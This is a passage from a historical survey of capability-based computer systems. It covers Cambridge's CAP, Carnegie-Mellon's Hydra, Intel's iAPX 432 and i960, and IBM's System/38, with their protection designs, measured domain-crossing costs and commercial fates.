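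File directories were one example. All directories shared the code of a directory manager, but each had its own segment of private data. A user had an enter capability for each directory and could not read or alter the private data directly. Before passing the capability to another program, the user could reduce its rights so that the program could look up files but not delete them.

The designers also split programs so that as little code as possible had special privileges. MAKEPACK, the procedure that created new protected procedures, needed privileged access to the filing system. A separate program with no privileges handled interaction with the user at the terminal, so programmers could change it without endangering anything else.

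CAP still relied on some fully trusted software. A procedure called ECPROC could write to capability segments as if they were data, which let it create capabilities. Wilkes and Needham compared such a procedure to the Royal Mint, which may legally do what would be forgery anywhere else. They also conceded that the microprogram could be seen as a kind of privileged kernel. Its designers had included checks so that faulty data from the operating system could not make it behave unpredictably. According to Needham and Walker, these checks made the microprogram larger and slower.

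### What Cook measured

Domain crossings had been one of the slow operations in CAL-TSS, and CAP's operating system depended on them. Douglas Cook studied their performance for his Cambridge doctorate. Cook (1979) reported in *In Support of Domain Structure for Operating Systems* that entering a protected procedure and returning took 240 microseconds. An ordinary procedure call took 12 microseconds, a twentieth as long.

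The total cost also depends on how often programs cross domains. Cook compared CAP with the simplest kind of conventional computer, which switches into privileged mode once for each request to the operating system and then runs without protection until it has finished. On CAP, the first `ENTER` of a request corresponds to that switch. Any further `ENTER`s that the operating system makes while handling the request are the price of dividing it into small domains. Cook added code to count them during runs of two large, heavily used programs:

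| | Algol 68C compiler | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the operating system | 11,786 | 1,733 |
| Further `ENTER`s | 2,810 | 6,135 |
| Further `ENTER`s per request | 0.24 | 3.54 |

Genesis, which generated the CAP operating system, relied heavily on directory and storage management services, which called other procedures. The compiler mostly read and wrote data, which required fewer calls. At 0.24 milliseconds each, the further crossings would have added about 0.7 seconds to the compiler's run and 1.5 seconds to Genesis's. Cook's paper does not give the total running times, so the percentage increase cannot be calculated.

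Cook concluded that a designer with suitable hardware need not worry too much about the overhead of domain crossings. He added that CAP's procedures could check their arguments less than conventional ones, which offset some of that overhead. But he tested only two programs on one machine, and had to decide more or less arbitrarily which procedures counted as part of the operating system. His figures also exclude the time CAP spent following chains of capabilities.

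The designers' choices suggest that the overhead did matter. Wilkes and Needham found it inconvenient and inefficient to have a separate protected procedure for every action that needed protection. They therefore introduced "software capabilities", unforgeable tokens that a program presents to a shared procedure to prove that it may request a particular service. Levy says the operating system made only limited use of protected procedures to represent individual objects, because each new object needed a new instance of the procedure, which took time and space.

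### The unused process tree

Wilkes and Needham wanted users of a large time-sharing system to be able to share out the resources they were given. A programming teacher, for example, might receive a share of the computer and divide it among the students without involving the system's managers. On CAP, the teacher's process would have acted as a coordinator for the students' processes, just as the Master Coordinator did for the teacher's. The design allowed any number of levels, although they expected to need at most two below the main operating system. In practice, they used only the Master Coordinator and the processes directly beneath it.

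One difficulty was that processes further down would have needed the main filing system, which they could reach only through protected procedures. But giving a lower process an enter capability would have broken the protection. Wilkes and Needham illustrated this with a procedure that has access to a confidential table and gives its callers only statistics:

1. A user who is allowed to call the procedure writes a coordinator and creates a process beneath it.
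2. The coordinator gives the lower process the enter capability, and the lower process calls the procedure again and again.
3. Sooner or later an interrupt stops the lower process while it is running inside the procedure.
4. The processor saves the contents of its registers so that the lower process can resume later. It saves them in a segment that the user's coordinator can read.
5. The coordinator searches them for confidential information, or for something that leads to it.

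Wilkes and Needham worried more about accidents than about deliberate attacks of this kind, since an error could expose the same information. They judged the problem fatal to a hierarchy of coordinators. Storing the state of every process centrally would have solved it, but would have meant giving up the design in which each coordinator managed its own processes.

The process tree still caused problems even though nobody used its lower levels. Every capability referred to its own process's resource list, so it meant nothing in another process. Two processes could exchange a capability only through a system procedure that made a new entry in the recipient's list. System 250 didn't have this problem because its capabilities referred to a table that all processes shared. Levy reports that CAP's designers came to think they had greatly overemphasized the process tree.

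They already had a replacement when their book appeared. *A Microprogrammed Operating System Kernel* (Herbert, 1978) described a new protection system for the same hardware, which would need only a new microprogram. It used one central list of capabilities, so a capability had the same meaning everywhere. It also had operations for revoking access permanently or temporarily, which the original CAP lacked.

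### Wilkes and Needham's judgment

Wilkes and Needham thought CAP had shown that a tightly protected general-purpose operating system could run without a privileged mode. They most stressed its ruggedness. A faulty program would soon try to use something for which it had no capability, and the hardware would stop it. If data was corrupted, only the few procedures with capabilities for it could be responsible. They reported that the filing system very rarely needed expert repair, and that when it did, the usual cause was a disk hardware fault. This is the designers' own account, and they had no comparable system without capabilities to measure it against.

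CAP encouraged modular programming more strongly than its designers had foreseen. Programmers began to routinely divide programs into protected procedures, even for tasks with nothing to protect, such as turning an error number into a readable message. Each procedure came with a complete list of what it needed to run, which made the operating system unusually easy to reorganize.

Fine-grained protection did not ensure that programs had only the authority they needed. Cook's thesis, *Evaluation of a protection system*, devised a measure of protection and applied it to the operating system. Wilkes and Needham acknowledged that his audit had found many programs with more privileges than they required. One source of excess privilege was SINMAN, the procedure that kept track of permanent files. It started out simple, but programmers added features without noticing how much power they were combining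 in one place. By the time the team noticed, all the programs that used SINMAN were working, so there was little incentive to change them. Every program also received a set of capabilities for convenience. One of these revealed the current user's name, which a dishonest system programmer could have used to make a program treat a particular person differently.

The original CAP had no general way to revoke access. Anyone who received a capability could save it in the filing system, and the object would then last as long as the capability did. Wilkes and Needham thought a central record of every capability would add too much overhead, and doubted whether revocation was necessary. They suggested that capabilities expiring at the end of a user's session might meet some of the need.

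They also argued against tagged memory, which Fabry had expected to win in the long run. CAP kept its capabilities in separate segments, so the system knew where to look when it saved them to disk or removed the objects they referred to. With tags, capabilities could be anywhere, and Wilkes and Needham thought the system would have to search large parts of memory for them. Tags also made every word of memory longer. The two expected memory to become the main cost of a computer and doubted that designers would pay for the extra bits unless tagging saved memory in other ways. Cambridge nevertheless chose tagged memory when it later helped develop CHERI, a capability design for modern processors.

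## Hydra at Carnegie-Mellon

While Plessey and Cambridge were building capability hardware, a group at Carnegie-Mellon enforced capabilities in software, as CAL-TSS had done. Their system, Hydra, was the kernel of an operating system for C.mmp, a computer that connected up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers to one shared memory. C.mmp grew out of a 1970 study of computers for artificial intelligence research, and the group developed C.mmp and Hydra between 1971 and 1977. In *HYDRA/C.mmp* (1981), Wulf, Levin and Harbison described the design, its measured performance and what they would have changed.

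### Why the designers chose capabilities

In 1971 few people had experience with multiprocessors, and the group did not know which file systems, schedulers or debugging tools would suit such a machine. They decided to build only a kernel and let users write the rest of the operating system as ordinary programs. Several versions of each facility had to run side by side so that users could experiment without disturbing one another.

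The kernel had to protect services that did not exist yet. It could not rank them by privilege, as Multics did, because there was no reason for one user's file system to be more privileged than another's. The group adopted Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities and, as Anita Jones proposed, extended them so that users could define new types of protected object.

The designers also wanted to separate policy from mechanism. A mechanism is something the kernel can do, such as switching a processor between processes, and a policy is a decision about how to use it, such as which process should run first. In Hydra, a user-level program called a Policy Module set each process's priority and time slice, and the kernel used those settings to schedule processes. Having the Policy Module make every choice would have given users more control, but each choice would have required a domain crossing, which was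 too slow.

Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) applied the same distinction to security in *HYDRA*, regarding protection as a mechanism and security as a policy. They therefore left the idea of an object's "owner" out of the kernel, because building it in would have ruled out some kinds of secure system. One drawback was that nobody could tell whom to charge for storing an object.

### Objects, types and rights

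Every resource in Hydra, such as a file, process or printer, was an object. Each object had a permanent 64-bit name, a type, a data part, and a C-list that held capabilities for other objects. In many earlier systems only running programs had C-lists. Hydra gave one to every object, so users could build new kinds of object out of existing ones. A directory, for example, could keep text names in its data part and the matching capabilities in its C-list.

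An object's type was the name of another object, called a type object, which represented all objects of that kind. The type object for files, for instance, held capabilities for the procedures that worked on files. The type of every type object was a special object named "Type", which was its own type. A user defined a new kind of resource by asking the kernel to create an object of type "Type".

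A Hydra capability contained an object's name and 24 bits of access rights. Sixteen of these bits controlled operations that applied to every kind of object, such as reading the data part or copying a capability out of the C-list. Whoever defined a type decided what the other eight bits meant for objects of that type.

Like System 250, Hydra converted capabilities to another form when it moved them to disk. The kernel replaced the memory address in an active capability with the object's permanent name.

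### What happened during a call

A Hydra procedure was an object whose C-list held the capabilities it needed on every call. The C-list could also contain templates, which described the arguments that callers had to supply. When a program called the procedure, the kernel created an object called the local name space to serve as the domain for that one call. The kernel copied the procedure's capabilities into this object and put a capability from the caller in place of each template. The new domain had no access to the rest of the caller's objects.

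A parameter template specified a type and a set of required rights. If the caller's capability did not match, the call failed. An amplification template specified these too, along with a set of new rights. If the capability matched, the kernel gave the procedure a capability for the caller's object with the new rights, which could exceed the caller's own. This rights amplification let a file system's procedures work on a file's internal representation, which the user could not access directly.

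Wulf, Levin and Harbison worked through a small example called Box. A box stores a single capability, and users can put one in or take it out only by calling the procedures `Deposit` and `Withdraw`.

1. The builder creates a type object for boxes and defines two rights, deposit and withdraw.
2. The builder stores the two procedures in the type object. `Deposit` contains an amplification template that accepts any box for which the caller has the deposit right, and grants full access to it.
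3. A user creates a box and receives a capability with the deposit and withdraw rights. It does not allow the user to read or change the box's data part or C-list.
4. The user calls `Deposit` with this capability and another for a file.
5. The kernel creates a local name space, checks the box's type and the deposit right, and puts in a new capability that gives full access to the box.
6. `Deposit` places the file's capability in the box's C-list and saves the box to disk.
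7. When `Deposit` returns, the kernel deletes the local name space, including the amplified capability. The user's own capability is the same as before.

The kernel blocks the user from copying the file's capability directly from the box. The user can give a colleague a capability for the box with only the deposit right, which makes the box a kind of mailbox.

Amplification also made it easier for one service to manage many objects, which had been awkward on MIT's PDP-1 and on CAP. In Hydra, the caller passed a capability for the object itself, so one pair of procedures could serve any number of boxes. But anyone with a powerful enough capability for the type object could make new amplification templates and open every box, so the builder had to keep that capability private.

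### Limits on what a procedure could do

A user who called a procedure had to trust it with the amplified rights. Hydra therefore had three rights that amplification could not restore once the caller had removed them:

- **Modify.** Without this right, the procedure could not change the object.
- **Environment.** Without this right, the procedure could not store the capability outside its local name space. It therefore could not keep using the caller's object after the call, as a procedure in the 1966 proposal could.
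- **Unconfined.** The caller removed this right from the capability for the procedure itself. The procedure could then change nothing it had brought to the call, so it had nowhere to hide a copy of the caller's data.

The last of these was a form of confinement, and would have suited the taxpayer with a borrowed tax program. But many useful procedures could not run under such limits. For instance, a procedure that read a file and recorded the date of last use in it had to change the file. Wulf and colleagues reported that programmers very seldom used confinement, and then mostly as an experiment.

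### The cost of a call

In spring 1977 Pat McGehearty recorded kernel operations while users started and exited two text editors and printed a small file. A protected call took about 70 milliseconds on average, and the return took another 43. Calls, returns and a few related operations made up 7 percent of requests to the kernel but 36 percent of the time spent handling them.

The group later improved the call mechanism and replaced the slower processors, which cut the time for a call to 20 to 30 milliseconds. The newer processors executed about 360 instructions per millisecond, so a call took as long as roughly 7,000 to 11,000 ordinary instructions. A call and its return together still took at least 40 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 milliseconds on CAP.

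Wulf and colleagues gave no time for an ordinary procedure call on C.mmp, but we can estimate it roughly. A PDP-11 program needs one instruction to enter a subroutine, one to leave it, and a few more to pass arguments and save registers. Ten instructions would take about 0.03 milliseconds, so a protected call and return took more than a thousand times as long as an ordinary one, compared with twenty times as long on CAP.

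Much of the delay came from how Hydra built domains. Every call created a local name space, and in the 1977 measurements, creating an object took about 30 of the 70 milliseconds. The kernel treated this short-lived name space much like a file that might last for years. During three weeks in 1978, Hydra destroyed about a million objects, over 98 percent of which had never been on disk.

The special rights added to the kernel's work. It would have been faster to give each local name space a single capability for the procedure than to copy everything in the procedure's C-list, but the kernel sometimes had to remove rights from individual capabilities, so it had to copy them.

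### How slow calls encouraged large domains

The designers expected this problem from the start. In 1974, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues warned that simple subroutines, such as one that calculates a sine, should not be Hydra procedures until better hardware was available. They advised using these procedures for fairly large pieces of code, or where the protection had to change.

Programmers could save time by putting several modules in one domain, but that domain then needed every capability that any of its modules used. If a compiler like the one in Hardy's story ran as a single Hydra procedure, the code that wrote debugging output would also have access to the private statistics file, which it did not need. Splitting the compiler into two domains would limit the damage from a bug, but each crossing between them would take tens of milliseconds.

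Levy's chapter *The Hydra System* concludes that domain crossings were so slow that programmers had to cross domains rarely, rather than write programs as collections of small, tightly restricted parts as the designers intended. Levy gives no measurements of domain size, but one of Hydra's file systems supports the conclusion. Its developers decided that protected calls were too slow for reading and writing data, so programs sent messages to a separate server process instead. A message exchange took about 14 milliseconds, roughly a third of the time for a call and return.

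Convenience, like speed, was an obstacle to least authority. Amplification templates let programmers choose which rights each procedure gained, but they gave all rights to most procedures that managed a type of object. Wulf and colleagues explained that this was easier than working out which rights a procedure needed. They doubted that it did much harm, since users had to trust those procedures anyway.

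### What Wulf and colleagues blamed

Wulf and colleagues blamed the PDP-11 for some of Hydra's worst problems. A program could address only 64 kilobytes at a time, although C.mmp had about 2.5 megabytes of memory. To reach more, it had to keep changing the registers that mapped its addresses to the shared memory. The group tested the effect on HARPY, a speech recognition program, using a 30-word vocabulary that fit within the limit. Adding the checks that a larger vocabulary would have required was enough on its own to make the program nearly three times slower. Users considered the small address space the machine's worst feature.

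The limit also affected capabilities, because programs could not use ordinary instructions on an object's data part and had to ask the kernel to copy the data into their own memory and back. Even the simplest kernel request took about half a millisecond, which the group attributed mostly to the PDP-11's architecture. The processors were also less reliable than expected.

Other faults came from the design. Besides its inefficient local name spaces, Hydra had too many kinds of rights, its designers thought. Seven rights controlled access to an object's data part and C-list, but programmers nearly always granted all or none. Hydra had no way to revoke a capability. The interface between the kernel and the Policy Modules was too slow, and the designers could not agree on how to fix it.

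The group also tried to build a full time-sharing system without enough people to write the editors, compilers and other software it needed. They neglected the command language on the grounds that any user could write a better one. Lampson and Sturgis, who had themselves confused a kernel with an operating system, thought Hydra's developers had made the same mistake. C.mmp seldom had more than a dozen users at once, and *The Hydra System* reports that programmers at Carnegie-Mellon generally did not choose to work on it.

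Despite these faults, Wulf and colleagues called the system "a great success" and still considered capabilities the right foundation. Users had built several directory systems, file systems and schedulers that ran side by side, and programs that mostly calculated lost little time to the kernel. The group believed that slow calls were a fault of their implementation and that a suitable processor should need no more than about a dozen instruction times to change domains. They never had the chance to build a second version. CAP's results suggest that hardware could have removed most of the overhead, though perhaps not as much as they hoped.

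The university retired C.mmp in March 1980 to make room for new projects. Carnegie-Mellon had already begun StarOS, a related system for another multiprocessor. *Capability-Based Computer Systems* dates StarOS to 1975 and says it simplified amplification by always granting full rights. Intel used Hydra as a model for its iAPX 432 processor, which moved much of object management into hardware.

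## Intel's iAPX 432 and its failure

Intel released the iAPX 432, a processor it had modeled on Hydra, in 1981. Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432* dates the start of the design to 1975. The processor's hardware checked a capability for every object a program used. Intel canceled the product in 1986 after very poor sales.

### From 8080 successor to "micro-mainframe"

Intel began the project as a successor to the 8080, its 8-bit processor from 1974, which powered early hobbyist computers. Shirriff's *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor* explains that most chip makers were adding minicomputer features to their processors gradually, while Intel wanted to go straight to a 32-bit "micro-mainframe". The new processor would do work normally done by an operating system, such as scheduling processes and passing messages between them. Intel hoped this would make programmers much more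 productive. In 1979 it settled on Ada, a new language sponsored by the US Department of Defense, because Ada's objects and tasks resembled the processor's.

According to The Chip Letter's *iAPX432*, project manager Bill Lattin told Intel's president, Gordon Moore, that the design was extremely complex and that he could not tell how good it was. Moore, who saw it as Intel's way into the computer business, reassured him. In March 1977 Lattin moved to Portland, Oregon, with seventeen engineers. Progress was slow, so Intel quickly designed the 16-bit 8086 as a stopgap. It came out in 1978 and later made Intel's fortune through the IBM PC.

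The 432's processor was too large for one chip, so Intel split it over two, one to decode instructions and one to execute them. A third chip handled input and output. Together, the two processor chips had 97,000 transistors, about twenty times as many as the 8080. Levy puts the design and layout of all three chips at more than 100 person-years. Intel eventually admitted to spending about $25 million on the project, and other estimates go as high as $100 million.

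### Four memory references for one byte

Intel called its capabilities access descriptors. Each was 32 bits long and held some access rights and two 12-bit numbers that identified an object. The first 432 kept capabilities and data in separate segments, as System 250 and CAP did. Later versions divided each segment into a part for data and a part for access descriptors, with different instructions for each. One object could then hold both without tagged memory, so a program needed roughly half as many segments.

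On System 250, one table gave the location of every segment. The 432 had many object tables, generally one for each process, and a directory that gave the locations of the tables. This example, with invented numbers, shows how a program reads one byte:

1. An instruction refers to slot 5 in the access part of a segment. The processor reads the access descriptor there, which grants the right to read and contains the numbers 9 and 210.
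2. The processor reads entry 9 of the directory, which gives the location of an object table.
3. It reads entry 210 of that table, which gives the object's base address and length.
4. It checks the access right and the length, then fetches the byte.

Each step can take a memory reference, so a program may need four references to read a single byte. Levy thought the overhead of the two table lookups was comparable to that of any virtual memory system. The 432 had small caches that held the results of recent lookups, much as CAP's capability unit did.

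Even simple arithmetic used memory heavily. The 432 had no general-purpose registers, so instructions took their numbers from memory or from a stack that was also in memory. The only constants an instruction could contain were 0 and 1. To add 7 to a number, a program had to fetch the 7 from a separate segment of constants. Instructions were between 6 and 321 bits long and could begin at any bit in memory, so the processor had to work out where each field ended before it could find the next.

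### A new domain for every call

Each module of a 432 program had an object that listed its procedures and private data. The module's author could give other programmers an access descriptor that covered only the public part of this list. A call then worked as follows:

1. The caller executes `CALL` and specifies a procedure in the public part of the list.
2. The processor sets up a context object, which holds the new procedure's stack, its place in the code and the access descriptors it starts with.
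3. The processor puts an access descriptor for the whole module, including the private part, into the context. It also adds one for the caller's arguments.
4. The procedure runs, and can reach only the objects it can find through its context.
5. `RETURN` switches back to the caller's context.

Early prototypes had to allocate memory for the context during each call, which took 300 microseconds. In later versions, the operating system prepared a supply of contexts in advance, and the time fell to under 100 microseconds. That was quick for a capability machine, at less than half of CAP's time for a protected call and return, though the 432's figure excludes the return.

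CAP programs could use a much faster ordinary call where they needed no protection. The 432 built a new context for every call, so even a call between two procedures in the same module that could reach much the same objects had the overhead of a domain crossing.

Slow procedure calls put off at least one likely customer. Shipman, in *The costs of modularity*, recalls a presentation that Intel gave at Tandem, which made computers for users who could not tolerate downtime. One of Tandem's engineers asked how long a procedure call took. The presenter looked it up and told him 250 microseconds, and the engineer walked out, followed by most of the software department. A call on Tandem's existing machine took 5 microseconds. This is one man's recollection decades later, but his figure for the Intel machine fits Levy's.

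The 432 improved on the 1966 proposal by limiting how long a called procedure could keep using its caller's objects. It gave each short-lived object a level number recording the call depth at which the program created it. The processor refused to copy an object's access descriptor into any segment that would outlast the object. A called procedure therefore could not keep access to its caller's short-lived objects after the caller finished, and the processor could safely reclaim those objects' memory all at once. Objects meant to last longer did not have this protection.

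Like System 250 and CAP, the 432 had no privileged mode. It borrowed rights amplification from Hydra. The part of the operating system that managed processes had power over them only because it held a special object that let it amplify rights to processes. Any programmer who defined a new type of object could obtain an equivalent object for that type.

### Slow programs and few buyers

A student project at Berkeley showed how slow the 432 was. In *A Performance Evaluation of the Intel iAPX 432* (1982), Hansen and colleagues compared it with the 8086, Motorola's 68000 and the VAX-11/780, a widely used minicomputer, and found that it had only a fraction of their speed. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) summarized the published results on small test programs, in which the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX. The Chip Letter estimates that the 432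 was about four times slower than the 80286, a simpler and cheaper Intel processor launched in 1982.

The choice of test programs put the 432 at a disadvantage. One program solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle usually solved with a procedure that repeatedly calls itself. Colwell and colleagues pointed out that on a 68000, more than 90 percent of that program's memory accesses came from procedure calls and returns. The test therefore mostly measured procedure calls, which the 432's design made slow.

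All these programs were also compiled with Intel's Ada compiler. Applegate and Coates (1982), in *The Intel 432/670 and Ada Performance Benchmarks*, timed several programs at the Naval Postgraduate School and did not try to separate the compiler's effect from the processor's. They reasoned that customers couldn't separate the two either, because Intel had no plans for an assembler, which would have let programmers write the 432's instructions directly.

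Developing software for the 432 was expensive. The three chips cost $1,500 and an evaluation kit cost $4,250. The Ada compiler cost another $30,000 and ran on a VAX or an IBM mainframe. Customers also needed a $50,000 hardware link to transfer compiled programs to the 432. A customer who already had a VAX would have spent $84,250 on the kit, compiler and link to run programs on a machine slower than the VAX. The 432 was also incompatible with Intel's other processors and poorly suited to most existing programming languages.

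Intel expected to sell 10,000 sets of chips in the first year, but by 1983 universities and customers had just over 100 systems. Levy partly blamed Intel for marketing the 432 too eagerly, before the hardware and software were ready. Moore later accepted much of the responsibility, saying that "we were so aggressive that the performance was way below par."

### How Colwell divided the blame

Robert Colwell studied the 432 for his doctorate at Carnegie-Mellon. He used Intel's own simulator, which showed what the processor did in every clock cycle and let him modify the simulated design to see how much faster it would run. The simulator was too unwieldy for large programs, so he and his colleagues studied the small ones that had first revealed the problem, even though Intel had designed the 432 for large systems.

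A 1985 article on the iAPX 432 described several separate faults. The Ada compiler did almost no optimization, so programs often recalculated results they already had and made unnecessary changes to the set of objects they could address. The processor spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting for memory, partly because data and addresses had to share 16 pins and partly because Intel's development system used a slow bus. One common benchmark would have run 20 percent faster with an unprotected procedure call for cases that didn't need protection. Decoding the variable-length instructions was a smaller problem, delaying the processor only 3 percent of the time.

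Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen gave a fuller account in *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988). The Chip Letter quotes their main figures, and Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, adds their estimate for the object design. The last column below converts each figure into a rough slowdown, so that 2 means a program takes twice as long:

| Cause | Reported effect | Slowdown |
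|---|---|---|
| Ada compiler | 25–35% of throughput lost | 1.3–1.5 |
| No constants in instructions, instructions starting at any bit | 5–10% of throughput lost | 1.05–1.1 |
| Narrow buses, no data registers and other hardware limits | 35–45% faster when improved | 1.35–1.45 |
| Object design | slowdown left after these repairs | 2–3 |

Fixing everything in the first three rows would have made the 432 about two to two and a half times as fast, not nearly enough to catch a machine 10 times as fast. Shirriff likewise takes the paper to show that an improved 432 would still have been slower than its contemporaries.

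The object design accounts for the largest slowdown in the table, but the figures do not isolate the effect of capabilities. The improvements in the third row included a cache for access descriptors, which would have sped up the capability mechanism itself. The slowdown in the fourth row comes from the 432's particular style of object design, in which every call created a new context. A capability machine with an ordinary call for use within a module might have been slowed less.

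### Whether the concept caused the mistakes

Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because Intel made basic mistakes, not because the machine was built around objects. In 1995 newsgroup posts, which Smotherman reproduces, Colwell called the 432 "a wonderful research project masquerading as a bad product". Another contributor suspected Carnegie-Mellon, where Hydra came from, of defending its own ideas. Colwell replied that this had no bearing on the work's technical merits.

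The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who admired the 1988 paper, argued about twenty years later in *Revisiting the Intel 432* that the object model took up so much of the chip, and presumably of the budget and the designers' attention, that Intel left out ordinary features such as registers and caches for data and instructions. On this view, Intel's devotion to the object model itself caused the poor engineering that Colwell blamed.

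The size of the chips partly supports Cantrill, because the design already needed two of them and had little room for anything else. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, agrees with Colwell that the hardware choices did more damage than the architecture, but thinks the limits of late-1970s manufacturing forced some of those choices.

Lack of chip space does not explain two of these design decisions, and capabilities did not require either one. Intel's designers left out constants other than 0 and 1 because they believed programs would rarely need others. They also let instructions start at any bit, which used up space because the chip needed extra circuitry to align them for decoding.

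Cantrill also blames the Ada compiler for making every function call a switch between contexts. Levy and the 1985 article instead attribute this to the processor's designers, who gave programmers no choice. If they are right, a better compiler could have removed wasted work within procedures but not the overhead of the call itself. The designers' decision followed from the capability concept, since Intel was trying to give every procedure its own domain, as Dennis and Van Horn had proposed. However, CAP's designers held the same principles and still provided an ordinary call.

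Critics have also disagreed about whether the lookups needed to get from an access descriptor to a byte slowed the 432 down. The computer designer Gordon Bell thought they obviously crippled it. *Descriptor-Based Object-Aware Memory Systems* (2025), a review of similar designs, still lists slow lookups through several levels of tables as a critical limitation of the early machines. Colwell never saw this slowdown in his simulations. The 432's address cache had only four entries, compared with 64 registers in CAP's capability unit, but he found four were enough. His test programs were small, though, and probably used few objects at a time. A large operating system with many objects might have missed the cache much more often.

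Hardware support did speed up at least one operation on the 432, passing messages between processes. Colwell and colleagues cited work by Cox and others showing that the processor's built-in instructions did this much faster than equivalent software. The gains came from moving a complicated, occasional operation into the processor. Procedure calls, by contrast, are so frequent that even a modest overhead on each one adds up.

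### A rebuilt 432 computes pi

In May 2026, Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* reported a new test in which the 432 outperformed an 8086, a very different result from earlier tests. A hobbyist known as MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a small computer around the two original processor chips, with a modern programmable chip in place of Intel's input and output processor. He wrote a program by hand to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. An 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long.

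He suggested that the 432's poor reputation owed more to the compiler than to the design. The result gives him some support, since it shows the chips could do arithmetic at a respectable speed. But it is a weak test of how much capabilities slow a program down. He confirmed in a comment that the whole program ran in a single context, so it never made the slow procedure calls. It also used the simplest form of addressing and kept values in the one register a program could make some use of.

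In a discussion thread of the same title, started by spc476, David Chisnall objected that a program calculating pi does mostly arithmetic on a small amount of data and no memory management. Programs that create many objects and pass them between modules would make the 432 do far more checking. Chisnall, who said he knew of the machine mostly secondhand, also doubted that the compiler could have been much better. Optimizing compilers save time by combining and rearranging small steps, but each of the 432's complex instructions contained many steps that the compiler couldn't separate.

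Intel's customers had no assembler, so they could not have written the hobbyist's program anyway. In 1982, programmers for the 432 wrote in Ada, and their compiled programs created a new context at every call.

Another commenter on the Hackaday article described working at Intel while the 432 was under development and expecting it to fail. The commenter had earlier led the design of a successful transaction-processing system on a Honeywell mainframe that also had protected domains. The team chose the boundaries between domains by hand and wrote the code in machine language to control how often programs crossed them. The commenter doubted that a compiler could ever draw such boundaries well enough for a commercial product. The account is anonymous, but it matches the experience of Hydra's programmers, who also had to keep crossings rare.

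### The i960 and BiiN

Intel kept developing the 432's ideas after the product failed. In the early 1980s it had three unrelated 32-bit processors in development: a successor to the 432, a design that resembled the VAX, and the 386. A task force kept the 386 and merged the other two into a new processor, the i960, which Intel announced in 1988.

The i960 corrected many of the faults Colwell had identified. It had plenty of registers and simple, fixed-length instructions. Intel sold it in four versions. The most advanced, the Extended architecture, kept the 432's object model and nearly the same set of operations. Intel also switched to tagged memory, adding a 33rd bit to every word. The version called "Protected" had conventional memory protection and no capabilities.

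All four versions of the i960 were physically the same chip. A customer who paid $174 for the simplest version also received the circuits for floating-point arithmetic, memory management and capabilities, but could not use them. By 1988, a single chip therefore had room for both an object model and a good set of registers, so the sacrifice that Cantrill described was no longer necessary.

The Extended version went first to a joint venture with the German company Siemens. The two companies had begun working together in 1983, with Intel responsible for hardware and Siemens for software. Many of the Intel team had worked on the 432. In 1988 Intel and Siemens turned the project into a separate company called BiiN, which sold computers designed to keep running when parts failed. Its smaller model supported 50 users and cost $43,000 to $80,000. The larger one could handle up to 1,000 terminals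 and cost as much as $815,000. The Unix-compatible operating system and utilities contained 2 million lines of Ada.

Intel and Siemens closed BiiN in 1989, 15 months after creating it, as the expected date of profitability kept slipping. They had spent $430 million and 1,700 person-years. Shirriff attributes the failure to a lack of demand for fault-tolerant Unix machines and does not mention slow processors. BiiN was compatible with existing Unix software, unlike the 432, but that did not create a market.

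The US military also used the Extended i960 in aircraft. In 1989 it chose the processor as one of two standard designs for avionics, and each F-22 fighter used 35 chips of a later, faster version. Intel charged thousands of dollars apiece for them. But the Air Force cut its planned purchase from 750 aircraft to 187, and Intel had stopped making the chips by the time the F-22 first flew in 1997. The military once paid Intel $22 million to restart production. In 2001 the Air Force began replacing the i960 in the F-22 with the PowerPC, a conventional processor.

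The simpler versions of the i960 did much better. Manufacturers put them in laser printers and graphics terminals, and in 1994 the i960 was the world's best-selling processor of its kind. When Intel redesigned the cheapest version to save space, it removed the memory management and floating-point circuits and much of the low-level code for complex instructions.

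## IBM's System/38 and AS/400

IBM delivered the System/38, its first computer with capability addressing, in 1980, a year before Intel released the 432. IBM still sells a descendant of it. The System/38 was a mid-sized business computer, typically shared by a dozen to several dozen people at terminals. Some of its ideas came from Future System, an IBM project of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and a laboratory in Rochester, Minnesota, adapted them for commercial customers. In 1988 IBM introduced the AS/400, which kept the System/38's basic architecture. The AS/400's operating system, OS/400, later became i5/OS and then IBM i.

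### Tagged pointers and a single-level store

IBM called its capabilities pointers. A pointer was 16 bytes long and referred either to a whole object, such as a program or a message queue, or to one byte in a segment. Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38* explains that the machine protected pointers with tagged memory. Each 32-bit word had a tag bit and seven error-correcting bits, all hidden from programs. When a program stored a pointer with a proper instruction, the hardware set the tags on all four of the pointer's words. Changing one of these words with an ordinary instruction cleared its tag.

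A pointer also had to start at an address divisible by 16. Otherwise a program could have forged a pointer from the last two words of one pointer and the first two words of the next.

Wilkes and Needham had argued that tags would make memory too expensive and force the system to search it for capabilities. On the System/38, the tag was one bit in forty. Each 512-byte page on disk had an 8-byte header that recorded whether the page contained pointers and where the first one was. The machine packed the page's tags into unused bytes of that first pointer and restored them when it read the page back. The System/38 could delete an object without searching memory for capabilities because, like CAL-TSS, it never reused an object's identifier.

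Permanent identifiers also made a single-level store practical, so programs could address memory and disk as one persistent space. A System/38 program used the same kind of 64-bit address for a record saved a year earlier as for one it had just created, and low-level code fetched the data from disk if necessary. The system did not need a conventional file system. Unlike System 250 and Hydra, it also did not have to convert capabilities when it moved them to disk.

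The single-level store caused one difficulty for database programs, which sometimes need to be sure that a change has reached the disk. Programs could not request this because the system hid the disk from them. IBM solved this by letting programmers specify how often the system should back up a particular object.

### The machine interface

IBM wanted to be able to redesign the hardware without breaking its customers' programs. Compilers for the System/38 therefore produced instructions for an imaginary machine, whose instruction set IBM called the machine interface. It had no registers. Some instructions operated on whole objects, such as queues and database indexes, and a single `ADD NUMERIC` instruction handled every type of number. A program became executable as follows:

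1. The compiler produced a template containing the program's instructions, its data and a table describing each item the instructions used.
2. The operating system passed the template to the `CREATE PROGRAM` instruction.
3. A translator turned simple instructions into code for the real processor, and complicated ones into calls to IBM's low-level routines.
4. The machine sealed the translated code inside a program object and returned a pointer for calling it. Users could not examine or alter the code.

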